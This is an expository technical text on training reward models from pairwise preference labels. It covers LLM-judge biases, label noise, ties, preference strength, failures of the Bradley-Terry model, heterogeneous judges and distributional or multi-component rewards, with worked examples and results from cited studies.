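A judge's label records the judge's own preference, so it is evidence of what people prefer only as far as judge and people agree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, the judges matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of the comparisons that people had not called a tie. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so the ties, which the percentage excludes, probably account for part of the shortfall.

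A label fixed by construction records the designer's belief about which answer people prefer. If a designer corrupts ten thousand explanations of tides, all ten thousand labels rest on the single assumption that people dislike this kind of corruption. The labels can't show how much people dislike it, because when the original always wins, no finite score gap fits best. They are also wrong wherever the edit failed to make the answer worse. Asking people to compare a sample of the pairs would help with both problems. If they picked the original in 176 of 200 pairs, the designer would know that the belief holds on average and that the score gap is about 2.

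### More labels, same bias

The judge's score for a response is s = r + b, where r is the score that would reproduce people's choices and b is the judge's bias. If the judge's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with scores s, a reward model trained on enough of them learns s.

Suppose people prefer an accurate short answer to a less accurate long one by a gap of 1, but the judge's bias toward length subtracts 1.5. The judge's gap is then −0.5, so the judge picks the accurate answer 38% of the time.

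| Independent labels on the pair | Standard error of the fitted gap | Typical distance from people's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels cuts the sampling error by a factor of ten but does not change the bias. It can even make the ranking worse. When a single label matches people's preference 38% of the time, the majority of 101 labels matches it less than 1% of the time, because averaging removes the noise that sometimes produced the right answer.

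Trained reward models show signs of this. Wang and colleagues compared their best model, trained on human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data appears to include pairs that GPT-4 judged. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on three sets of difficult test pairs with human labels, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on three sets that GPT-4 had labelled. The models also differ in size and in the rest of their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive. However, a general difference in skill would not explain why the gap is so much larger on GPT-4's labels.

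### The data-processing inequality

Let H stand for what people prefer, J for the judge and D for the dataset that the judge labels. Suppose D depends on H only through J, meaning that once the judge is fixed, people's preferences have no further influence on the prompts, responses or labels. Then

I(H; D) ≤ I(H; J),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and the proof is short. Together, J and D reveal I(H; J) bits about H, plus whatever D adds once J is known, which is zero by assumption. Since J and D together can't reveal less than D does alone, D reveals at most I(H; J).

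Suppose that, before seeing any labels, we think people are equally likely to prefer brief or detailed answers to factual queries, and that the judge's preference matches theirs with probability 0.85. Knowing the judge's preference exactly would give 0.39 bits of information about people's preference, so labels from this judge can't give more than that, however many we collect.

The condition fails if people influence the dataset in some other way. Someone who writes the prompts, throws out bad pairs or drops a recipe after looking at its output adds information that didn't pass through the judge. A judge that runs code or looks up a source also adds information, so J has to include the test results or the source for the inequality to apply.

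The limit also compares the dataset with the judge, not with what the reward model knew before training, so a generated dataset can still add coverage and knowledge. Coverage matters because the reward model can't learn the judge's opinion about a new kind of response until some pair elicits it. In the tides example, each further question about people's taste can add information, up to its own limit in bits. This is how the synthetic pairs in West-of-N could improve a reward model even though the ranker had learned only from human labels that the developers already had. The dataset can also pass on knowledge that the judge has and the reward model lacks, such as the fact that the Moon causes most of the tides.

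In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on pairs of responses labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They enlarged the dataset from 600 to 300,000 pairs by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so coverage grew while the labelling model stayed the same. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the large model scored the picks. For each small model, they recorded the highest average score across all the numbers of candidates they tried.

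That score rose roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of pairs, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the previous one. For the smallest model, this curve had an R² of 0.992, but log M fit almost as well (0.990), so the exact shape is uncertain. Both curves flatten quickly when plotted against M. The 70-billion-parameter model supplied both the labels and the test scores, so the experiment measures how closely the small models match its preferences, and copying its errors would raise a small model's score.

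### Random flips

The simplest kind of label error is a slip that has nothing to do with the responses. Suppose each label flips with probability e. If the better response would win with probability p, the dataset now marks it as chosen with probability

q = e + (1 − 2e)p.

A small change in the gap g changes p by p(1 − p) per unit, and so changes q by (1 − 2e)p(1 − p). The Fisher information is the square of this slope divided by the variance of the label:

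I(g) = (1 − 2e)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)).

With e = 0 it reduces to the familiar p(1 − p). The table uses e = 0.2.

| Win probability p | True gap | Information, no flips | Information, 20% flips | Reduction | Gap that an ordinary fit finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 2.8-fold | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.042 | 3.8-fold | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 5.9-fold | 1.05 |
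| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 46-fold | 1.35 |

Labeling errors remove far more information from lopsided pairs than from even ones. At p = 0.99, the information comes from the rare reversals, but errors raise the share of reversed labels from 1% to about 21%, and the true reversals can't be told apart from the errors.

The last column shows the fitted gap if training ignores the flips. This gap is the log-odds of q, which keeps the order of the responses but can never exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Flips also shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so log-odds no longer add along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each with odds of 4 to 1, flips reduce both odds to 2.1 to 1. Those odds would imply 4.5 to 1 for A over C, but the flipped labels give 3.3 to 1. Labels that fitted Bradley-Terry exactly therefore fail the cycle test after uniform flips. If the flip rate is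 known, fitting q in place of p in the loss removes both distortions but can't recover the lost information.

Shen and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. With 30% of the labels reversed, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. The lower end of that range can be close to chance, because if a model's best accuracy is 65%, random guessing would keep 77% of it.

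Labels can follow the Bradley-Terry model that the loss assumes even when a third of them favor the lower-scoring response. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always choosing the higher-scoring response, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels were reversed. The score again rose roughly as √(log M), with a slightly looser fit (R² between 0.947 and 0.963). These reversals fall mostly on pairs with close scores. Uniform flips can violate the model even at a much lower rate, because they are as likely for a pair with a gap of 5 as for a near-tie.

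### Errors that lean one way

Judges also make errors that depend on the order of the responses or on how the responses look. Order effects are easier to handle. Norman and colleagues presented every MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far each judge's share of wins for the response shown first departed from one half. The departures ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 still departed by 0.083.

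Other tests found larger effects. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on one of its two datasets of long texts, GPT-5.2 reversed its preference in 55.6% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, because it chose the same slot both times.

The direction of position bias also varies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges on average favoured the first slot on every criterion, from relevance to safety. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot before and after the order was swapped for 795 pairs of summaries, and it chose the second slot in 794 of them.

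Position bias can be detected by swapping the order of the responses, but not by repeating the same prompt. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts, yet had the two largest position biases. Suppose position adds κ to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. With a true reward gap of 1 and κ = 2, the better response wins 95% of the time in the first slot and 27% in the second. If the pipeline randomises the order, the average is 61%, and an ordinary fit estimates the gap as 0.45. The bias then acts much like random noise, shrinking the gap without changing which response scores higher. If the pipeline always puts the stronger model's answer first, the reward model learns to favour that model's style.

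Many pipelines ask in both orders and keep only the pairs on which the verdicts agree. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds among the kept pairs are

exp(g + κ) × exp(g − κ) = exp(2g).

The position term cancels, but the fitted gap is twice the true gap, and in this example the filter discards 71% of the pairs. Random ordering makes κ identifiable, so modelling κ directly avoids both effects.

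A preference for length can't be randomised away, since length belongs to the response. Studies seem to disagree about how strong it is. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict for any of the 21 judges. But Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini pairs with equal content, one of them with authoritative-sounding elaboration. It chose the elaborated answer every time, though it penalised obvious filler. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of cases.

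The last two tests isolate the preference better because they hold quality roughly constant. In ordinary pairs, length and quality vary together, and a preference for elaboration that resembles substance can offset a dislike of padding. Results also depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for elaboration in cheap models and none in the frontier models.

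The labels alone cannot reveal the size of such a bias if every response has a free quality score, because that score can absorb the judge's bonus for elaboration, just as free scores absorb the effects of fixed features in Yan's model. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgements, where even 26 times as many comparisons did not separate quality from the bonus. A "debiased" score therefore depends on a prior assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to elaboration. Where the benchmark made this assumption true, the correction helped five cheap judges find more of the five best answers, increasing the share by 20 to 32 percentage points. On two datasets where quality and length were correlated, the correction removed real quality and made the ranking worse.

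They propose two remedies. The first is to write a terse and an elaborated version of the same content and give both the same quality score, so that any difference in their win rates must come from the bonus. A pipeline that already edits responses can produce such pairs with little extra work. The second is to test whether the correction improves agreement with trusted labels on at least ten responses, and to leave it out if it doesn't.

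### Probabilities and ties

A binary label discards whatever the judge or annotator knew about the strength of the preference. Let z be a label between 0 and 1 for the first of two responses. The loss becomes

−z·log sigmoid(g) − (1 − z)·log sigmoid(−g),

which is the usual loss when z is 0 or 1. For one pair it is lowest at g = log(z/(1 − z)). A label of 0.75 therefore asks for a gap of 1.10, where a label of 1 asks for as large a gap as possible.

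If a judge picks the first response with probability 0.9, recording 0.9 instead of a random pick removes the sampling noise. Coarser labels remove part of it. Liu and colleagues consider labels whose average equals the true probability, such as a label of 1 for 80% of cases and 0.5 for the other 20%. The label's variance is 0.09 if only 0 and 1 are allowed, 0.04 if 0.5 is also allowed, 0.01 with levels at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and zero if the probability itself is recorded. The variance of the fitted gap falls in the same proportion.

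They tested this with two small language models and five runs per setting, taking the probabilities from an existing reward model. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind and on RewardBench.

| Label | Llama 1B, held-out | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
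| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain on RewardBench came from adding the middle option, and little of it appeared on held-out pairs. The simulated labels had the right average by design, but labels from human annotators may not. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, though that percentage is hard to estimate for two answers one has just read.

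A judge's probability has a similar weakness. If a judge is 99% sure of an answer that 70% of people prefer, training on its probability pushes the reward gap toward 4.6, while people's choices imply a gap of 0.85. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Soft labels from a teacher reduce the variance, but the student still learns the teacher's errors, and learns them sooner because the labels are less noisy.

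A tie is a label of 0.5, which pulls the gap between the two rewards towards zero. Labelling an answer and a padded copy as a tie trains the model to score them equally, which a recipe with only winners and losers can't do. Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. With 25% ties, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma and hardly changed for Llama. The loss against the true probabilities improved far more, falling from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma and from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama. Ties thus mainly kept the gaps from growing too large. When every pair was a tie, both models learned to score all responses the same.

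The Rao-Kupper model treats a tie as a separate outcome. The first response wins with probability exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + λ·exp(r₂)), where λ ≥ 1 sets how common ties are. At λ = 2, a win, a loss and a tie each have probability 1/3 when the two responses are equal. Liu and colleagues consider the extra parameter unnecessary for a reward model, and counting each tie as half a win for each response does come close. With λ = 2 and a true reward gap of 1.39, this simpler rule gives a fitted gap of 1.25.

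### Strength and ratings

A label such as "much better" tells the learner that the gap is large without saying how large. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares two ways of using this, with strength m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- margin loss: −log sigmoid(gap − m)
- scaled loss: −m·log sigmoid(gap)

Training with the margin loss keeps widening the gap between the two rewards until it is well above the margin m. The scaled loss treats a "much better" pair as if it occurred three times in the dataset. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss on 6,766 pairs. They also started from a model that had first been trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

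| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, after training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0. Given the size of the test set, each of these scores has a standard error of about half a point, so the advantage of the scaled loss is plausible but modest. The gain from combining ratings with comparisons is easier to explain, because ratings place responses on a scale that all prompts share, which comparisons within a prompt can't do, while comparisons pick up differences that a five-point rating rounds away. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

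Preference strength can also be inferred from signals that annotators weren't asked to provide. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method ranks the comparisons in a group by such a signal and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. It uses only the order of the signals within each group, so they need no common unit. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals, with 30 runs each, on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair.

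| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 points |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Response time | No benefit |

Using annotator agreement as the signal matched ordinary Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs, although each pair needs several annotations. Response times had worked in the simulations, but MultiPref's annotators also had to write justifications, which probably obscured how long they spent choosing. A pipeline with model judges could imitate the agreement signal by using several different judges, since repeated calls to one judge would measure only that judge's consistency.

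*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the reward model's output to a probability for each score from 1 to 9. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. A response can then have an uncertain score, or two likely ones. Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1%.

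The method can also use labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which steer the model's scores towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. After training on role play and general conversation, the overall results on a role-play test were 66.3 for Bradley-Terry, 67.9 for Bradley-Terry with a margin, 68.1 for the new loss and 70.2 for the new loss with quality labels. Adding a margin to Bradley-Terry closes most of the gap with the new loss, so the extra labels probably matter more here than the form of the model.

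The effect of those labels depended on who supplied them. In the general-purpose training data, the quality labels came mainly from a model, with simple manual corrections. At all four model sizes, adding them raised accuracy on a test of verifiable correctness by 1.1 to 2.1 points but lowered it on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The paper suggests that the drop may come from errors in the model's labels on tasks without a checkable answer.

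## When one scale does not describe the preferences

Ties, ratings and preference strengths help to place responses on one scale of reward. They can't help if no such scale reproduces the win rates, which can happen even when the preferences have a consistent order.

Suppose explanation A of the tides is explanation B with one error corrected, while explanation C comes from another model and takes a different approach. Judges prefer A to B 95% of the time and split evenly between B and C. Under Bradley-Terry, B and C then have the same score, so A should also beat C 95% of the time. But A might win only 52% of those comparisons, because the corrected error matters little compared with the other differences between A and C.

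A is still the best of the three, and the majority preferences don't form a cycle. But the log-odds of A beating C no longer equal the sum of the log-odds of A beating B and B beating C. The rates also violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least 95% of the time.

### Similar responses are easier to compare

A and B share nearly all their text, so a judge has only the correction to think about. Comparing A with C means weighing clarity against depth and one structure against another. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, an economics paper, describes a chooser who receives a noisy signal of which option is worth more, and the precision of that signal depends on the pair. In the notation used so far,

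log-odds = β_ij × (r_i − r_j),

with a separate sharpness β_ij for each pair. A is better than B and C by the same amount, but the log-odds are 2.94 against B and 0.08 against C, so the judge is about 37 times as sharp on the similar pair. Bradley-Terry uses one β for all pairs, and the fit turns the extra sharpness into a larger score gap.

Correlated noise gives the same result. The random-utility reading of Bradley-Terry assumes independent noise in the judge's score for each response, but a judge who dislikes the approach that A and B share will mark both down. That shared noise cancels when the judge compares A with B, but not when the judge compares either with C. If the noise is normally distributed with equal variance, a correlation of 0.999 between the scores for A and B produces the rates in the example. Later versions of Thurstone's model allow such correlations.

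Altered pairs are especially prone to this similarity effect because they are meant to differ in only one attribute. (An edit that judges overlook, like the hidden false cause in Xing's example, has the opposite effect.) Altered pairs also tend to have win rates close to 1, where small errors matter most. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) compares two preference models. In both, B has a 2% chance of beating C, but A's chance of beating B is 98.01% in one and 99.99% in the other. Under Bradley-Terry, A therefore beats C half the time in the first model and 99.5% of the time in the second.

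### Debreu's recordings and Tversky's dollar

Luce's axiom about the odds between two options is also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gérard Debreu objected to it in a 1960 review of Luce's book. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells his example, which involves a recording of Debussy and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. A listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5 and is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings.

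Bradley-Terry fits these rates exactly, with strengths of 3, 2 and 2. When the listener can choose among all three, Luce's axiom gives the Debussy a probability of 3/7, or 43%, even though a second recording of the Beethoven is no reason to want the Debussy less. Like the red bus and blue bus example, this counts against Plackett-Luce but not against Bradley-Terry for pairs.

An example associated with Amos Tversky does affect pairwise comparisons. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* describe three options: a trip to Paris, the same trip plus a dollar, and a trip to Rome. Someone undecided between the cities will always choose Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, but the extra dollar won't decide their choice between Paris and Rome.

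Tversky's model, elimination by aspects, explains both choices. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its importance, and rejects every option that lacks it. With two options, the aspects they share can't decide anything, so

P(A beats B) = (weight of aspects only A has) / (weight of aspects that only one of them has).

If each city has aspects worth 1,000 and the dollar is worth 1, Paris plus a dollar beats Paris with probability 1 but beats Rome with probability 1,001/2,001, or 0.5002. The explanations of tides work the same way. Suppose A and B share aspects worth 215 that C lacks, A alone has aspects worth 19, B alone has aspects worth 1, and C has aspects worth 216 that A and B lack. Then A beats B with probability 19/20 = 0.95, B beats C with probability 216/432 = 0.5, and A beats C with probability 234/450 = 0.52.

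### Training on altered and natural pairs together

Edited pairs alone usually form no loops, so the conflict appears only when a pipeline adds ordinary comparisons. If the three pairs in the example are equally common and the model can score each response independently, the closest Bradley-Terry fit gives these predictions.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95% | 80% |
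| B over C | 50% | 35% |
| A over C | 52% | 67% |

Every prediction is off by about 15 points, and B scores 0.64 below C even though judges find them equally good. B scores lower because the dataset also contains a corrected version of B, which nearly always beats it.

When a reward model uses shared features instead of a free score for each response, the result depends on the proportions of altered and natural pairs. Suppose the response with an error corrected wins 95% of altered pairs but only 52% of natural ones. If the model has a single weight for that correction, the weight will depend on how much of the training data is of each kind.

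| Altered pairs among those that differ in errors | Fitted weight on a corrected error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.02 |
| 90% | 2.28 |

If the model learns a weight of 0.5 for a friendly tone from other comparisons, a friendly answer with the error scores higher than a plain correct one in the first row and lower in the other two. The developer may have chosen the proportions based only on cost.

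One solution is to fit a separate sharpness for each source of pairs, so that altered and natural pairs share one reward but can differ in how reliably judges see it. This requires the same attribute to vary in both sources. If natural pairs never differ in errors, the data determine only the product of the weight on errors and the sharpness of altered pairs. Even when natural pairs do differ in errors, a log-odds of 0.08 is hard to measure, because a standard error of 0.04 takes about 2,500 labels.

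### Judges who disagree

One scale can also fail when the labels come from people or models with different preferences. If half the judges follow Bradley-Terry with scores of 2, 0 and −2 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent, A beats B with probability (0.88 + 0.50)/2 = 0.69, and B beats C at the same rate. A single Bradley-Terry model that matches both rates would predict 0.83 for A over C, but the mixture gives (0.98 + 0.50)/2 = 0.74, because the indifferent judges cap every win rate at 0.75.

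*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't always represent a mixture of several, even if every individual judge follows the formula exactly. The error in this example is modest, because strong stochastic transitivity still holds and, when all pairs are equally common, the closest fit predicts 0.65, 0.65 and 0.78, which keeps the right order.

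Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat disagreement as a case of hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the criterion the judge applied. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit combines the hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the whole set.

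The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally common, and a free score for every response. The loss must also have a minimum, which a ridge penalty guarantees. Under these conditions the fitted scores have the same order as the Borda counts, but the theorem does not cover the gaps between scores. Without a penalty, the order follows from the retrodictive criterion, because all responses face the same opponents, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

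Each judge here picks the response with the higher score. If the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's score, and the noise meets a mild condition, the fitted order also matches the order of the judges' average scores. An example in the proofs shows that the two orders can differ without the assumption of independent, identically distributed noise.

| Response | Score for 60% of judges | Score for the next 30% | Score for the last 10% | Average score | Borda count |
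|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response A has the highest average and wins a majority against both rivals, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first because B beats C 90% of the time. For judges like these, the Borda count averages each response's percentile across the judges' rankings. A judge who would be badly harmed by a response therefore counts no more than one who mildly prefers the alternatives, if both rank the response in the same place.

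In general, we can't infer average scores from comparisons. Suppose response A is worth 0 to every judge, and response B is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest. The labels split evenly, as they would if B were worth 1 to half the judges and −3 to the rest. B's average is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so no amount of anonymous data can show which response is better on average. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to noisy judges.

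### When the sampling affects the ranking

Real datasets don't contain every pair equally often. Shirali and colleagues show that if both responses come from the same sampling distribution, the fitted order follows a weighted Borda count, in which comparisons with frequently sampled responses count for more. They prove this for DPO and note that similar conclusions hold for reward models. The result doesn't cover altered pairs, because one response in each pair depends on the other.

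In one example, two equally common types of judge give three responses scores of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). If the first two responses appear equally often in the data, raising the third's share from 2% to 4% moves the first above the second in the fitted ranking, although nobody's preferences have changed. With all three equally common, halving the judges' sharpness puts the second back above the first. Small changes can reverse the order because the first two responses are almost tied when compared directly, at 49.8% to 50.2%.

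Another analysis in the same paper used 5,101 people's answers to a Pew survey question about buying an electric car. With uniform sampling, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average estimated reward. A moderate change in the sampling changed the Borda winner. The question was selected from a larger set of surveys, and turning answers into rewards required assuming a choice model, so the example shows that reversals can occur in realistic data but doesn't measure how often they do.

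The number of judges matters too. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in a Borda count estimated from a sample of users. The bound falls as the number of users grows, but once each user has labelled enough pairs, more labels from the same users barely lower it. The same limitation applies to a pipeline with five model judges if they are meant to represent a broader population.

### Several qualities, one exchange rate

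Synthetic pipelines often make pairs under several criteria and train one reward model on all of them. Suppose one recipe varies only accuracy, and the judge picks the more accurate answer 90% of the time. Another varies only politeness, and the judge picks the politer answer 95% of the time. The fitted weights are 2.20 for accuracy and 2.94 for politeness, so the reward model scores a polite wrong answer above a curt correct one, even though no pair in the data compared the two. The relative size of the weights came from how noticeable each recipe's edits were to the judge.

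If the same pairs vary in both qualities, the rate depends instead on the number of labels under each criterion. Suppose the same judge prefers the curt correct answer 90% of the time when judging accuracy and 5% of the time when judging politeness. The correct answer then gets the higher reward only if accuracy labels make up more than 53% of the data. If a developer buys more politeness labels to reduce noise, the reward model will also give politeness more weight.

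Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF by training reward models based on LLaMA-2-7B on its helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, or both. They used the models to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 68.2% for the combined one.

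The researchers had to create part of this conflict. In the original data, most harmlessness prompts tried to provoke bad behaviour and most helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests, so a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs under the opposite criterion. A pipeline whose recipes use clearly different prompts may also avoid much of the averaging on its training data, but that data then doesn't establish which criterion the reward model should apply to a new prompt that resembles both.

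### Separating the judges

The most direct remedy is to model the groups of judges explicitly. A Bradley-Terry mixture gives each group its own scores and sets

P(i beats j) = Σ_h ω_h · sigmoid(r_i^(h) − r_j^(h)),

where ω_h is the share of judges in group h. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", and identification is a large part of the difficulty. In the earlier example with an indifferent half, each win rate is 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the rate among the other judges. A single population whose labels flip 25% of the time would produce exactly the same data.

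Two populations of judges can rank responses differently and still produce the same pairwise preferences. Suppose half the judges in one population rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, while in another population all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but B ranks first for none of the judges in the first population and a third of those in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states generally that pairwise preferences can't identify the distribution of judges' types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) makes the same case for three-way preferences.

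In both examples, linking labels from the same judge also resolves the ambiguity. A judge who compares A with C twice will pick A both times with probability 0.61 if half the judges are indifferent, but 0.55 if everyone agrees and labels flip independently. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) accordingly models clusters of users, and *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user and gives it to the reward model as an input. Synthetic pipelines have an advantage here because they can record the judge, rubric and recipe behind every label with almost no extra work.

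Shirali and colleagues use linked labels for a smaller correction. The average win rate across judges is approximately

sigmoid(m) + ½ · sigmoid″(m) · V,

where m and V are the mean and variance of the score gap across judges. In the mixed-judge example, ignoring V would give 0.73 for A over B and 0.88 for A over C. The correction gives 0.69 and 0.72, close to the true 0.69 and 0.74. Estimating V requires a second label from the same person, because anonymous labels don't determine it.

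Another approach keeps the groups' interests separate instead of averaging them. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting group preferences as different objectives and looks for policies that can't improve on one without losing on another. This avoids accidentally fixing how much one group's preferences count against another's, but someone still has to choose among the policies it finds.

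### Rewards with a spread

Distributional rewards record disagreement but not who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions, one that gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, and one that gives it a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Ranking responses by a low quantile of the distribution, here the 1% quantile, penalises those with conflicting labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that Bradley-Terry is a special case of such models under suitable distributional assumptions.

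| Reward model trained on both criteria | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions alone made the results slightly worse, and the gain came from the cautious ranking. With 187 pairs, the fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is convincing, but the fall to 20.3% could be chance. The spread also worked as a diagnostic. In the first version, the reward model's means explained 53% of the variation in scores when it trained on both criteria, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

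These models don't solve the similarity problem, because they treat the scores of two responses as independent. A mean-and-variance model could fit the rates for A, B and C by giving C a very large variance. But if a corrected version of C beats the original 95% of the time, C's variance would also have to be small, so no choice of means and variances fits all the comparisons. To fit them, a model would need to represent how much of the uncertainty two responses share.

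### Rewards with several components

A vector reward gives each response a separate score for each criterion. Training each score only on pairs labeled for its criterion avoids pooling the criteria into one score, and the developer then chooses explicitly how to weight them. The scores still need a common unit, because the scale of each one depends on the noise in that criterion's labels. Pairs that force a trade-off, such as a polite wrong answer against a curt correct one, provide that unit.

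*The Missing Coefficients* infers such trade-offs from one user's choices, representing them as weights. The weights must be positive and sum to one, which fixes their scale and lets a separate parameter describe how consistently the user chooses the higher-scoring option. In simulations with only ten comparisons, intervals meant to contain the true weights 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time. But the simulated users followed the method's model and prior, so the test doesn't cover users whose choices violate Bradley-Terry.

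*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the components without labelled criteria. The method subtracts the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, then uses principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a reward, and a small set of labelled pairs determines how to weight these rewards for a new user.

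They argue that the method is approximately related to preference learning, but their derivation doesn't establish this. For small score gaps with an average of zero, the Bradley-Terry objective favours the unit-length direction with the least variance, not the most. The matrix they analyse, the average of d dᵀ, also stays the same if any pair's labels are reversed. It therefore describes how the responses differ, but not which differences people prefer, and the sign of each direction is arbitrary. If a pipeline's pairs differ mainly in response length, length will dominate the first component even if people have no preference about it.

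The results are better than the theory. The experiments used 550,000 pairs and, for the smaller model, embeddings from an existing 2-billion-parameter reward model. The first component alone scored 73.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary trained reward. It may have done this well because the embeddings came from a reward model, whose features already vary strongly with reward. On pairs about humour, the best of the top 100 components scored 96.4%, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary reward. On user-friendliness, the best scored 79.8%, compared with 50.6%.

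These best components were chosen on the test itself, and each category had little more than 80 examples. The best of 100 components guessing at random would score about 64% on such a test, so luck doesn't explain the humour result, but the reported gains are probably too large. A user's actual gain depends on how well a few labelled pairs can identify the right component.

### Is the order enough?

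Defenders of Bradley-Terry can reply that a reward model used only to choose among finished responses has to rank them correctly but doesn't need accurate probabilities. The mixed-judge example supports them, because the model ranked the responses correctly even though its predicted probabilities were off by several points.

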